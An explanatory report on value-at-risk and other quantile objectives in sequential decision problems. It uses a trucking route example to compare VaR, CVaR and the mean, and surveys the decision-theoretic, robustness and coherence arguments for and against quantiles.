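# Value-at-risk and quantile objectives in sequential decisions

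## What does it mean to optimise a quantile of the return?

An agent with a quantile objective chooses the policy that maximises a chosen percentile of its total reward. In reinforcement learning and operations research, the more common objective is to maximise the average. With the 10th percentile as its objective, the agent maximises the amount it can count on collecting in nine runs out of ten, and how much it collects in the worst tenth of runs doesn't affect its choice. In finance, this quantile is called value-at-risk, or VaR.

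Quantile objectives appeal to people who make promises about most cases. Li, Zhong and Brandeau (2017), in *Quantile Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a physician who chooses a drug regime for a cautious patient by the 0.10 quantile of the health gain, the gain the patient has at least a 90% chance of reaching. Amazon also uses a quantile to set performance targets for its cloud services. Gilbert, Weng and Xu (2016), in *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes*, give the target as the 99.9% quantile, whereas Li and colleagues, citing the same Amazon paper, describe it as satisfying 99% of customers. In 1996 an amendment to the Basel accord, the international agreement on bank capital, made VaR the measure for calculating how much capital a bank must hold against market losses. For banks that calculate this with their own models, the revised Basel rules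 have since replaced VaR with expected shortfall, an average over the worst outcomes, but keep VaR for checking the models against actual results.

### The decision process and its return

The standard model for repeated decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities and a reward function. At each step the agent observes the current state, takes an action and collects a reward. The process then moves at random to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The number of steps is called the horizon. If the process has no last step, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards so that their sum stays finite.

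A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions. A Markov policy depends only on the current state (and perhaps on the time), while a history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened so far. The return of one run is the sum of its rewards,

$$R=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}r_t ,$$

with γ = 1 where nobody discounts. Since the transitions are random, R is a random variable, and every policy gives it a distribution. If only the mean of that distribution matters, some deterministic Markov policy is always optimal. For VaR this fails: Hau, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs*, point out that every optimal policy may depend on the history, so that a search among Markov policies alone can end with a worse result. Deterministic policies still suffice.

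A quantile of R reflects only the randomness of the process itself, not any uncertainty the agent may have about the transition probabilities.

A small example will do for all the definitions. A haulier sends a truck on a trip with two legs and chooses the road at the depot. The motorway pays 20 on each leg without fail, a return of 40. The mountain road is clear with probability 0.9 and icy with probability 0.1. If it is clear, the first leg pays 30 and the second pays 20 or 50 with equal probability. If it is icy, the first leg pays nothing; the second pays nothing with probability 0.6 and costs 100, through an accident, with probability 0.4. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives the distribution of the return on the mountain road:

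| Return t | P(R = t) | P(R < t) | P(R ≤ t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 80 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1 |

The mean is 54.5, so a haulier who cares about the average takes the mountain road.

### Value-at-risk

For a level α between 0 and 1, the value-at-risk of the return is

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R)=\max\{t : P(R<t)\le\alpha\}.$$

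Because P(R < t) ≤ α holds exactly when P(R ≥ t) ≥ 1 − α, VaR is the largest amount that the return reaches with probability at least 1 − α. In the table, it is the return in the last row where P(R < t) does not exceed α. At α = 0.05 VaR is 0, because P(R < 0) is 0.04 and the next entry, P(R < 50), is 0.10. VaR is 50 at α = 0.10 and 80 at α = 0.60.

The quantile objective asks for the policy π with the highest such value,

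$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R^{\pi}),$$

where $R^{\pi}$ is the return under π. The objective is static: VaR applies once, at the start, to the return of the whole run. On the motorway VaR is 40 at every level below 1. A haulier with α = 0.05 compares 0 with 40 and takes the motorway; with α = 0.10 the comparison is 50 with 40, and the truck goes over the mountain. As Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives*, note, small levels favour conservative behaviour and large levels favour aggressive behaviour aimed at the upper part of the distribution. So "maximise a quantile" is not yet a description of an attitude to risk. Somebody has to supply α.

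At α = 0.10 the mountain road wins because both icy outcomes fall below the quantile. Outcomes below the quantile make up the ignored tail. Their total probability is at most α, and their size does not affect the objective.

### Signs, and two quantiles at one level

Sign conventions cause a good deal of confusion in this literature. In this report, R is always a return, so higher is better, and a cautious agent has a small α. Banks usually count losses as positive numbers and quote the complementary level, so their "99% VaR of 3 million" is a VaR of −3 million at α = 0.01 in our convention. For response times, where lower is better, the return is minus the waiting time, so Amazon's 99.9% quantile becomes the 0.001 quantile of the return.

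The other matter concerns outcomes that land exactly on the level. Li and colleagues define the quantile at level τ (their letter for α) as

$$Q_\tau(R)=\inf\{x : P(R\le x)\ge\tau\}.$$

This is the lower quantile, and the VaR defined above is the upper quantile. They are nearly always equal, but they differ when some set of worst outcomes has a total probability of exactly α. On the mountain road, P(R ≤ 0) is exactly 0.10, so at α = 0.10 the lower quantile is 0 and the upper quantile is 50. The haulier therefore takes the motorway when maximising the lower quantile and the mountain road when maximising the upper one, although both objectives can be described as maximising the 10% quantile. Gilbert and colleagues give a smaller example with three outcomes, whose probabilities from worst to best are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The lower median is the worst outcome and the upper median is the middle one.

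Putting both definitions in the same form shows the reason for the split. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, write the upper quantile as the largest t with P(R < t) ≤ α and the lower quantile as the supremum of the t with P(R < t) < α. One can think of α as a limit on the total probability of the low outcomes that the agent disregards. The upper quantile's condition allows this total to equal α, while the lower quantile's requires it to be smaller, so a worst outcome with probability exactly α still counts under the lower quantile.

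Definitions of VaR differ between papers. Both papers by Hau and colleagues define it as the upper quantile. Xia and Pan (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, call the lower quantile VaR, and Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues also maximise the lower quantile. From here on, VaR means the upper quantile unless a result depends on the other convention.

The choice of convention makes no difference if the return has a continuous distribution with no gaps. In a finite process with a finite horizon, deterministic policies can produce only finitely many cumulative probabilities, so the conventions disagree only at finitely many levels, and a slight change in α removes the disagreement. But textbook examples use round numbers, so the level often equals one of these cumulative probabilities exactly. The distinction also determines whether some algorithms are correct. In a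 2023 paper, Hau and colleagues found that Li and colleagues had stated their recursion for the lower quantile with a weak inequality where it needs a strict one, and this inequality determines whether the agent may use the whole allowance.

Whichever convention is chosen, a small change in probability can make the quantile jump. If the chance of ice rises from 0.100 to 0.101, the upper quantile at α = 0.10 drops from 50 to 0. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues treat this as the main obstacle to learning from data, since a small error in an estimated probability can move a cumulative probability across α and greatly change a policy's value.

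### Conditional value-at-risk

The commonest alternative to VaR is conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, which banks tend to call expected shortfall. It is the average return over the worst α share of outcomes. For the mountain road at α = 0.10, the worst tenth consists of the accident (0.04) and the empty trip on ice (0.06), and the average is

$$\frac{0.04\times(-100)+0.06\times 0}{0.10}=-40 .$$

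At α = 0.05, the worst 5% of the distribution includes all of the accident's probability and 0.01 of the next outcome's 0.06. The average over this 5% is −4/0.05 = −80. Averaging only the outcomes strictly below VaR would wrongly give −100, and averaging all those at or below it would wrongly give −40. An outcome has to be split like this whenever only part of its probability falls within the worst α.

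A formula that takes care of the slicing by itself is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\max_{z}\left(z-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\,(z-R)^{+}\right),$$

where $(z-R)^{+}$ is the amount by which the return falls short of z, or zero if it does not. The maximum occurs at z = VaR. With α = 0.10 and z = 50, the expected shortfall below z is 0.04 × 150 + 0.06 × 50 = 9, and 50 − 9/0.10 is again −40. There is an equivalent description: CVaR is the lowest mean obtainable by shifting probability towards bad outcomes, provided that no outcome's probability grows by more than a factor of 1/α. At α = 1 no shift is possible and CVaR is the ordinary mean. As α approaches 0 it approaches the worst outcome.

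The criteria rank the two roads as follows:

| Criterion | Mountain | Motorway | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 54.5 | 40 | mountain |
| VaR, α = 0.05 | 0 | 40 | motorway |
| VaR, α = 0.10 | 50 | 40 | mountain |
| Lower quantile, α = 0.10 | 0 | 40 | motorway |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | −80 | 40 | motorway |
| CVaR, α = 0.10 | −40 | 40 | motorway |

If the accident gave a return of −1,000 instead of −100, neither VaR figure for the mountain road would change, but its CVaR at α = 0.05 would fall from −80 to −800.

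Li and colleagues extend their method to what they call CVaR, but Hau and colleagues showed in 2023 that the formula defines a different quantity. Applied to returns, the formula gives the average of the best 1 − α share. For the mountain road at α = 0.10, that average is 65, while CVaR is −40.

### Four uses of a quantile

A paper with "quantile" or "VaR" in its title may address any of several problems, which can lead to different decisions from the same numbers.

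The quantile itself may be the objective. Li and colleagues study this problem, as do Hau and colleagues in both their papers, and it is the subject here. At α = 0.05, the truck's best route under this objective is the motorway.

VaR may instead be a constraint, as when a firm maximises the mean return while keeping VaR at or above some floor. Suppose the floor is 0 at α = 0.05. The mountain road just meets it, since the probability of a negative return is 0.04. Its mean is also higher, so the firm sends the truck over the mountain, which is the opposite of its decision when VaR at the same level was the objective.

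A nested objective applies VaR at every step to the immediate reward plus the value of what follows. At α = 0.05, it gives the mountain road a value of −100, whereas the road's static VaR is 0.

The last use is the one that most often misleads readers from machine learning. In distributional reinforcement learning, the agent estimates the whole distribution of the return for each action, and a list of quantiles is a convenient way to store it. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) introduced QR-DQN, a widely known method of this kind. For every state and action, QR-DQN keeps N numbers, each with weight 1/N, and trains them to estimate evenly spaced quantiles using an asymmetric penalty. For the 0.1 quantile, the penalty per unit of distance is 0.1 when a sampled return is above the estimate and 0.9 when it is below, so the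 expected penalty is lowest where a tenth of the samples fall below the estimate.

QR-DQN then averages the N numbers and takes the action with the highest average. With N = 20, a perfectly trained set for the mountain road would have one estimate at −100, one at 0, nine at 50 and nine at 80. Their average is 53.5, close to the true mean of 54.5, and the truck goes over the mountain. The estimate of the bad outcome gets only its ordinary weight in the mean. Dabney and colleagues write that C51, the earlier distributional method they improved on, performed as well as it did "despite still acting by maximizing expectations". QR-DQN raised the median score on a suite of Atari games by 33% over C51 through a better way of learning the distribution, with no change in the attitude to risk.

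Later methods can change the agent's attitude to risk in a separate step. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) replaces the fixed list with a network that takes any level as input and returns the corresponding quantile. An agent that draws levels uniformly and averages the results is still maximising the mean. It becomes risk-sensitive only if someone chooses a distortion, a function that gives some levels more weight than others. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents the field in the same two stages, first the distribution and then a rule for turning it into a single score, an approach that goes back to work by Yaari in 1987. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies such a network to costs, where high values are bad. Averaging over all levels gives the expected cost, and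 averaging over only the levels above a cut-off gives its CVaR.

Choosing actions by a trained quantile network's estimate at level 0.05, instead of the average, comes closer to a quantile objective but still need not maximise the quantile of the whole return. Hau and colleagues observed in 2024 that earlier methods for learning CVaR policies without a model of the process all assumed that some Markov policy is optimal. That assumption generally fails for both CVaR and VaR.

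## Why would anyone choose a quantile instead of an average?

With the quantile objective at α = 0.05, the haulier's truck stays on the motorway and earns 14.5 less per trip, on average, than it would over the mountain. Defenders of quantiles give several reasons for accepting this loss. Decision theorists have most fully developed the argument that an average requires numerical values for the outcomes, while people can often only rank them.

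### When there is only a ranking

Suppose somebody replaces every return x by m(x), where m is continuous and strictly increasing. Then for every t

$$P(m(R)<m(t))=P(R<t),\quad\text{and therefore}\quad \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(m(R))=m(\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R)).$$

Since m preserves order, the policy with the highest VaR before the change still has the highest VaR after it. Manski (1986), in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, the working paper behind a 1988 article, proved this invariance and pointed out that expected utility lacks it. A ranking by the mean is guaranteed to stay the same only under a change of unit or zero point. Suppose a haulier decides that losses hurt ten times as much as the accounts show and multiplies every negative return by 10. The accident now counts as −1,000 and the mountain road's mean falls from 54.5 to 18.5, so a haulier who maximises the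 mean switches to the motorway. A haulier who maximises VaR, at any level, keeps to the same road as before.

The invariance holds for the return of a whole run, not for single rewards, so someone has to rank complete runs. Squaring non-negative rewards keeps them in order but can reverse the order of the runs. For example, a run with rewards of 30 and 30 has a higher total than a run with rewards of 0 and 50 (60 versus 50), but a lower total once each reward is squared (1,800 versus 2,500).

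Gilbert and colleagues build their preference-based decision process on such a ranking. They argue that the reward function is often unknown, and that getting one from an expert means asking for many difficult numerical trade-offs, so they ask only for an order on complete histories. Their algorithm repeatedly halves the range that contains the best quantile. This also requires a distance between outcomes, but the difference in rank is enough. In *Quantile Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert and Weng (2016) consider human feedback such as "excellent", "good" and "bad", and replace the rewards with a ranked list of end states. This keeps the ranking manageable, whereas the number of complete histories can grow exponentially with the horizon.

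*Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (Rostek, 2010) uses school grades, careers and online ratings as further examples of what goes wrong with an average. If grades A, B and C are worth 3, 2 and 0, a certain B has a higher average than an even chance of A or C. If they are worth 5, 2 and 0, the even chance has the higher average. The recommendation is arbitrary because it depends on arbitrary numbers.

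### What the axioms require

Anyone who uses only the ranking of outcomes has little choice but to use a quantile. Chambers (2009), in *An Axiomatization of Quantiles on the Domain of Distribution Functions*, considers rules that turn a distribution into a single amount and shows that only quantiles meet three conditions. The rule must respect every increasing rescaling, satisfy a technical continuity condition, and never score a distribution lower than one that it dominates. One distribution dominates another if its probability of falling below any threshold is never higher. Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022), in *One axiom to rule them all*, drop the continuity and dominance conditions by also requiring invariance under rescalings with flat stretches. *An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles* (2021) instead weakens the invariance condition, requiring only that the value stay the same when probability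 moves around entirely above it or entirely below it. A wider family of generalised quantiles then qualifies.

These theorems may not apply to a rule that doesn't produce an amount. Manski's second model, a target-probability problem, maximises the probability of exceeding a fixed critical value. It too requires only a ranking.

Rostek starts from choices instead of distributions, using the framework of Leonard Savage, whose 1954 axioms are the classic foundation of expected utility. Her central axiom requires every option to have a pivotal event. Outcomes outside that event can change without affecting the choice, as long as those better than the pivotal outcome stay at least as good as it and those worse stay no better. An agent who satisfies this and four other axioms chooses as if maximising a quantile at a single level. That level can range from 0, for a pure pessimist who considers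 only the worst outcome, to 1, for a pure optimist who considers only the best.

In an earlier draft under the same title, Rostek (2007) keeps two of Savage's axioms unchanged: preferences must form a consistent order, and the agent must not be indifferent to everything. The draft drops others, including the sure-thing principle, under which an outcome that two options share does not affect the choice between them.

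The truck example shows what giving it up means. Suppose that with probability 0.05, whatever the weather, a strike stops all traffic and the haulier receives compensation of 100 on either road. The icy outcomes then have probability 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095, so at α = 0.10 the mountain road's VaR is 50 against the motorway's 40, and the haulier takes the mountain road. If the strike costs the haulier 50 instead, returns below 50 on the mountain road have probability 0.145. Its VaR drops to 0, and the haulier takes the motorway, whose VaR is still 40. The roads haven't changed, but the strike now makes up half of the worst 10% of outcomes, which the haulier may disregard. (For the same reason, the right level changes as a run unfolds; *Static and Dynamic Quantile Preferences* avoids this problem with a recursive preference, which is a nested objective.) With the mean, the strike adds the same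 amount to both sides and never affects the choice.

Whether this is a fault depends on why the haulier has a quantile objective. If the haulier has promised a customer a result in 90% of cases, the strike uses up some of the 10% in which the promise allows failure. This is harder to defend when the haulier only wants to know which road is better.

Manski found that a quantile maximiser never strictly prefers a dominated option but can be indifferent between it and the better one, which is even harder to defend. If safety barriers turn the mountain accident from −100 into 0, VaR at α = 0.10 is 50 with or without them. Manski proposes breaking such ties with further criteria, and a second quantile at level 0.03 would break this one in favour of the barriers. But this only works for exact ties. If the barriers cost 1 per trip, they lower VaR from 50 to 49, so the haulier does without them.

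Insurance gives the same result on a larger scale. Rostek models a simplified version of the American Medicare drug plans, in which premiums are fair and full cover is available. Every risk-averse maximiser of expected utility buys full cover. Among quantile maximisers, only those at level 0 buy full cover, and some buy no insurance. Rostek presents this as a testable prediction, and writes that nobody should use the model where the spread of outcomes matters.

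The ordinal argument for quantiles is strong for grades and verbal ratings, where distances between outcomes have no agreed meaning. It is weaker for money, because those distances do mean something and a haulier who ignores them loses information.

### When the data contain errors

Robustness is a different kind of reason, because it concerns estimation. Suppose the haulier has records of 100 mountain trips whose frequencies match the table exactly, and a clerk enters one return of 80 as −80,000. The estimates change as follows:

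| Estimate from 100 trips | Correct records | One wrong entry |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 54.5 | −746.3 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | −80 | −16,080 |
| VaR, α = 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| VaR, α = 0.10 | 50 | 0 |

A larger typing error would lower the mean and CVaR further, without limit. Neither VaR estimate would change any further, because the wrong entry counts as one low observation whatever its size. But at α = 0.10, a single entry is enough to move the VaR estimate from 50 to 0.

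Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and Sensitivity Analysis of Risk Measurement Procedures*, call an estimate robust if a small change in the data-generating distribution can cause only a small change in the distribution of the estimate. The sample quantile is robust wherever the true quantile is unique, but the sample CVaR is not. They also found a general conflict between robustness and subadditivity, the property that makes a risk measure reward diversification. One compromise they suggest is to average the quantiles between two levels, leaving out the most extreme outcomes.

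Kou, Peng and Heyde (2013) argue that risk measures used in regulation should be robust. Two banks with the same portfolio should face about the same capital requirement, even if their models differ in the far tail, where data can hardly distinguish them. Their paper, *External Risk Measures and the Basel Accords*, recommends the median of the outcomes beyond VaR instead of the mean. For continuous returns, this median equals VaR at half the level, so the proposal is in effect a stricter quantile.

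A quantile's protection against wrong low entries depends on α, because they can pull the estimate down arbitrarily far once their share of the records exceeds α. With 100 records and α = 0.05, six such entries are enough. A cautious agent with α = 0.001 has almost no protection and few genuine observations from which to estimate the quantile. Robustness is therefore a better argument for the median than for the small values of α that cautious agents use.

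False entries may also be deliberate. Rostek describes a planner who asks N citizens how dense a road network they want, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their preferences are spread uniformly. If the planner builds to the mean answer, citizens gain by exaggerating. With ten citizens, everyone who wants 0.55 or more reports 1 and everyone who wants 0.45 or less reports 0. No citizen can gain by misreporting if the planner builds to the median instead. In Rostek's simulations the median gave higher expected welfare at every population size, even though the planner aimed to maximise total welfare. The uniform distribution helps the median here, because its mean and median coincide.

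Rostek also notes that a quantile exists even when a distribution's tail is so heavy that it has no mean, which can happen in non-life insurance. This matters less for decision processes, since bounded rewards over a finite horizon always have a mean.

All these arguments assume that the extreme observation is an error, a lie or an artefact of the model. If the truck really had lost 80,000, the mean and CVaR should change, and it would be a defect that VaR at α = 0.05 does not. Each estimator gives the same result whether the loss is real or not, so someone has to know where the number came from.

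### Scoring a forecast

A statistic is elicitable if it minimises some expected loss, so that forecasts of it can be compared by their average loss on past data. The mean is elicitable too, because it minimises expected squared error, so elicitability is no reason to prefer a quantile to an average. It does give VaR an advantage over CVaR, which is not elicitable on its own.

For a quantile, the loss is the asymmetric penalty that QR-DQN uses. With a forecast y and an observed return r, this quantile-regression loss is

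$$\ell_\alpha(r-y)=\begin{cases}\alpha\,(r-y) & \text{if } r\ge y,\\ (1-\alpha)\,(y-r) & \text{if } r<y.\end{cases}$$

Raising y by a small amount increases the loss at rate 1 − α when the return lies below y and reduces it at rate α when the return lies above. For a continuous distribution the slope of the expected loss is therefore

$$(1-\alpha)P(R<y)-\alpha P(R>y)=P(R<y)-\alpha .$$

The expected quantile loss of an estimate y has a negative slope below the quantile and a positive slope above it, so its minimum is at the quantile. A bank can compare two VaR models by their average quantile loss over past days. A learning agent can adjust y after each sampled return without a model of the distribution.

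Hau and colleagues showed in 2024 that when returns are discrete, every forecast from the lower to the upper quantile minimises the expected loss. On the mountain road at α = 0.10, every forecast from 0 to 50 has the same expected loss of 9.45, so a learning rule can settle on a forecast well below the VaR of 50.

CVaR has no such loss function, as Gneiting showed in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2011). The truck is enough to see why. At α = 0.10 the mountain road has a CVaR of −40, and so does a contract that loses 40 for certain. If CVaR were the unique minimiser of some expected loss, −40 would be the best forecast for both. Now let a coin decide between the road and the contract. The expected loss of any forecast is the average of its expected losses in the two cases, so −40 would have to be the best forecast here too. But the worst tenth of the combined distribution consists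 of the accident, with probability 0.02, and 0.08 of the certain loss, which gives

$$\frac{0.02\times(-100)+0.08\times(-40)}{0.10}=-52 .$$

Fissler and Ziegel (2016), in *Higher Order Elicitability and Osband's Principle*, found a way round this: VaR and CVaR are elicitable as a pair. One suitable loss for a VaR forecast z and a CVaR forecast c is

$$L(z,c;r)=e^{c}\left(c-z+\frac{(z-r)^{+}}{\alpha}-1\right).$$

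For any c, the expected loss is lowest where $z-\mathbb{E}(z-R)^{+}/\alpha$ is highest. By the formula for CVaR given earlier, this happens at z = VaR, where the expression equals CVaR. Substituting this value leaves an expected loss of $e^{c}(c-\mathrm{CVaR}-1)$, which is lowest at c = CVaR. So a bank can score CVaR forecasts if it also forecasts VaR, and VaR's advantage in scoring is then only that it needs one number instead of two. Being easy to score makes a statistic more useful as a forecast, but doesn't show that anyone should maximise it.

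### Promises about most cases

The most practical reason, and the one behind Amazon's targets, is that many commitments are stated as percentages. Gilbert and Weng attribute the web industry's preference for quantiles to the skewed distributions common in services, where a few very bad cases can dominate an average.

A quantile objective fits a service promise only if the provider can still choose how much to promise. Once a contract fixes both the percentage and the time limit, such as 99.9% of requests within 300 milliseconds, the promise is a constraint, and the provider can minimise cost among the policies that meet it.

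The percentage also has to count the right thing, which may be whole web pages rather than individual requests. If a page needs 100 requests, and each is independently slow with probability 0.001, about 9.5% of pages contain at least one slow request, even though 99.9% of requests are fast.

Gilbert and Weng also recommend quantiles for decisions that an agent will make only once or a few times, where good runs have no chance to make up for bad ones. The haulier's choice depends heavily on the number of trips. For a single trip with α = 0.05, the motorway is better because its 5% quantile is 40, while the mountain road's is 0. Over 250 independent trips a year, the motorway earns 10,000, while the mountain road earns 13,625 on average with a standard deviation of about 600, so its 5% quantile is about 12,600. With the same α, the haulier should therefore send every truck over the mountain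 if the promise concerns the year's total, provided that one accident cannot end the business before earnings from other trips make up for the loss.

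## What does a quantile fail to measure?

An agent with a quantile objective at α = 0.05 can choose, once only, between a sure 10 and a gamble that pays 12 with probability 0.96 and loses 1,000,000 with probability 0.04. A return below 12 has probability 0.04, which is within the 0.05 that the agent may disregard, so the gamble's VaR is 12 and the agent takes it. The mean of the gamble is

$$0.96\times 12+0.04\times(-1{,}000{,}000)=-39{,}988.48 ,$$

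and its CVaR is about −800,000. If the loss were a thousand times larger, the mean would drop to about −40 million and VaR would still be 12. Nor does the agent need a premium of 2 to accept the risk, since a gamble paying 10.01 would also beat the sure 10.

Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, explain that VaR gives the smallest loss among the worst α share of cases, so it does not measure how much larger the other losses in that share can be.

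If the agent can also set the stake by multiplying the gamble by any factor k, VaR becomes 12k. The agent maximizes this by making k as large as possible, which also increases the possible loss.

A quantile doesn't measure how far outcomes lie above or below it. At α = 0.05, an agent that maximizes VaR prefers a sure 10 to a gamble that pays 9 with probability 0.1 and a million with probability 0.9, because the gamble's VaR is 9.

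One reply is to use a quantile further into the tail. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) recommends the median of the outcomes beyond VaR, which Kou, Peng and Heyde proposed for regulation. For the first gamble this median is −1,000,000, so the agent would refuse. But if the loss had probability 0.02 instead of 0.04, the median would be 12 again. A stricter quantile leaves out less of the tail, but it still ignores the size of the losses in the part it leaves out.

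The same paper warns against too much sensitivity to the tail. A pedestrian has a tiny chance of being killed by a car, and if death counts as an infinite loss, the expected shortfall of a walk is infinite, which implies that nobody should ever go out. This is a weak argument for quantiles because it depends on the loss being infinite. The mean loss is then infinite too, and with a large finite loss the walk can be acceptable under both measures.

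### Four axioms and two loans

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, approached the matter from the other end, by listing properties that any measure of risk should have. They treat risk as a capital requirement, the amount of cash ρ(X) that someone must add to a position with return X to make it acceptable. If a position is acceptable when its probability of a negative return is at most α, then ρ is VaR with the sign reversed, ρ(X) = −VaR_α(X). A measure is coherent if it satisfies four axioms:

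- Monotonicity: if X is at least as high as Y in every scenario, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
- Translation invariance: adding a sure amount m lowers the requirement by m, so ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) − m.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(kX) = kρ(X) for every k ≥ 0.
- Subadditivity: ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

VaR satisfies three of the four axioms for a coherent risk measure: monotonicity, translation invariance and positive homogeneity. It violates the fourth, subadditivity, which for returns requires VaR(X + Y) ≥ VaR(X) + VaR(Y). Consider two independent loans that each lose 100 with probability 0.04 and otherwise return 0. At α = 0.05, each loan alone has a VaR of 0. The probability that at least one loses 100 is 1 − 0.96² = 0.0784, which exceeds 0.05, so the VaR of the pair is −100.

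An investor with enough money for two loans can hold one of each or double the stake in the first:

| Holding | P(lose 200) | P(lose 100) | VaR, α = 0.05 | CVaR, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 0.0016 | 0.0768 | −100 | −103.2 |
| Twice the first | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | −160 |

A quantile doesn't measure how large the losses beyond it are. Suppose two loans default independently, each with probability 4%. An investor can put everything into one loan and lose 200 if it defaults, or split the money equally and lose 100 for each default. Both holdings lose 8 on average. If VaR is the 5% quantile of the return, it is 0 for the single loan, which loses money 4% of the time, and −100 for the split, which loses money 7.84% of the time. An investor who maximises VaR therefore puts everything into one loan, and is then 25 times as likely to lose 200. CVaR, which is coherent, averages the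 worst 5% of outcomes and prefers the split.

The two loans don't have to fail independently. *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) requires only two events that each have probability at most α, with a probability above α that at least one occurs. If the two loans could never fail together, the pair could not lose more than 100, yet its VaR would still be −100.

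The failure means that a bank can be risky even when each of its parts looks safe. Acerbi and Tasche imagine a regulator who sets each branch's capital requirement according to its own risk. If two branches each held one of these loans, neither would need any capital, but the bank as a whole would need 100.

### When subadditivity does hold

If returns are jointly normal, VaR behaves well. For a position with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

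$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha=\mu-z\sigma ,$$

where z depends only on α and is 1.645 at α = 0.05. Means add up when someone combines two positions, and the standard deviation of the sum is never larger than the sum of the standard deviations. So VaR(X + Y) ≥ VaR(X) + VaR(Y) whenever z is not negative, which is to say for α up to 0.5. Föllmer and Weber note that this extends to elliptical distributions, a family that includes the normal and some distributions with fatter tails, in which all portfolios have the same shape of distribution and differ only in location and scale. The price of this good behaviour is that VaR then carries no information about risk beyond the scale. An investor with normal returns could rank portfolios just as well by mean and standard deviation.

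Real returns have fatter tails than the normal distribution. Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2005), in *Subadditivity Re–Examined*, describe them by a tail index a, where the probability of a loss greater than x shrinks roughly like $x^{-a}$, so a lower index means a fatter tail. Take two independent positions whose losses exceed x with probability exactly $x^{-a}$ for x ≥ 1. Each has a VaR loss of $\alpha^{-1/a}$. A very large total loss nearly always comes from one of the two positions alone, so the total exceeds x with probability of about $2x^{-a}$, and the VaR loss of the pair is about

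$$\left(\frac{2}{\alpha}\right)^{1/a}=2^{1/a}\,\alpha^{-1/a}.$$

Subadditivity requires $2^{1/a}\le 2$, which holds when $a$ is at least 1. The pair needs about 1.26 times the capital of a single position when $a = 3$, and 4 times as much when $a = 1/2$.

Daníelsson and colleagues prove that VaR is subadditive when the tail index a is greater than 1, even if the positions depend on each other, provided that the probability level α is small enough. Most financial assets have a tail index between 3 and 5. In simulations at the 5% and 1% levels, violations of subadditivity were very common at an index of 1 and rare or absent above it. They were also almost absent in a model fitted to the daily returns of Microsoft and Goldman Sachs shares.

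The exceptions that Daníelsson and colleagues name are assets that usually hardly move but occasionally jump, such as pegged currencies and short-term bonds that may default. In one example, two independent assets have standard normal returns, except that with probability 0.009 a shock lowers the return by 10. The 1% VaR is a loss of 3.1 for either asset and 4.9 for an equal split between them. Daníelsson and colleagues regard such cases as easy to identify and treat separately. That may suffice for a bank measuring a portfolio it already has, but an agent that maximises VaR searches for the option with the highest score, and VaR overrates options with rare large losses.

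A stricter level doesn't remove the problem either, because for any α one can choose two loans that each fail with a probability just below α. A stricter level removes only particular counterexamples. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* points out that a textbook counterexample disappears above the 98% level, and the original two loans are no longer a counterexample at α = 0.03.

### Splitting the money and tossing a coin

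An investor can combine the two loans by putting half the money into each, or by tossing a coin to choose one loan and putting all the money into it. The split loses 50 or more with probability 0.0784, so its VaR is −50. The coin toss loses 100 with probability 0.04, so its VaR is 0, the same as for either loan. Authors use "convexity" for properties of both operations, which causes confusion.

Splitting averages the payoffs, so a measure that rewards diversification should be concave here, meaning that the VaR of the split should be at least the average of the two VaRs. VaR fails this requirement for the loans. It even fails the weaker requirement that Föllmer and Weber start from, that the split be no worse than the worse of its two parts.

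This also makes the best portfolio harder to find. If a share w of the money is in the first loan, VaR at α = 0.05 is the higher of −100w and −100(1 − w), which is lowest at an equal split and rises towards either end. Suppose the second loan now pays 5 in interest when it doesn't fail. Putting everything into it gives a VaR of 5, the maximum, but an investor who starts with almost all the money in the first loan and improves the portfolio in small steps ends with only the first loan, at a VaR of 0. Acerbi and Tasche warn of such false optima, which can't occur with a convex measure of risk.

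The coin toss averages the distributions, and here VaR is much better behaved. Let X and Y have VaRs a and b at level α, with a ≤ b, and let M be the result of choosing X with probability p and Y otherwise. Then

$$P(M<t)=p\,P(X<t)+(1-p)\,P(Y<t).$$

At t = a, both probabilities on the right are at most α, the first by the definition of a and the second because P(Y < a) ≤ P(Y < b) ≤ α. So P(M < a) ≤ α, and the VaR of M is at least a. For any t above b, both probabilities exceed α, so P(M < t) does too, and the VaR of M is at most b. The VaR of a mixture therefore lies between the VaRs of its parts.

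So randomising between two policies can't beat the better one. This also applies to a policy that tosses coins along the way, at least in a finite process, because the agent could toss all the coins in advance and then follow the resulting deterministic policy.

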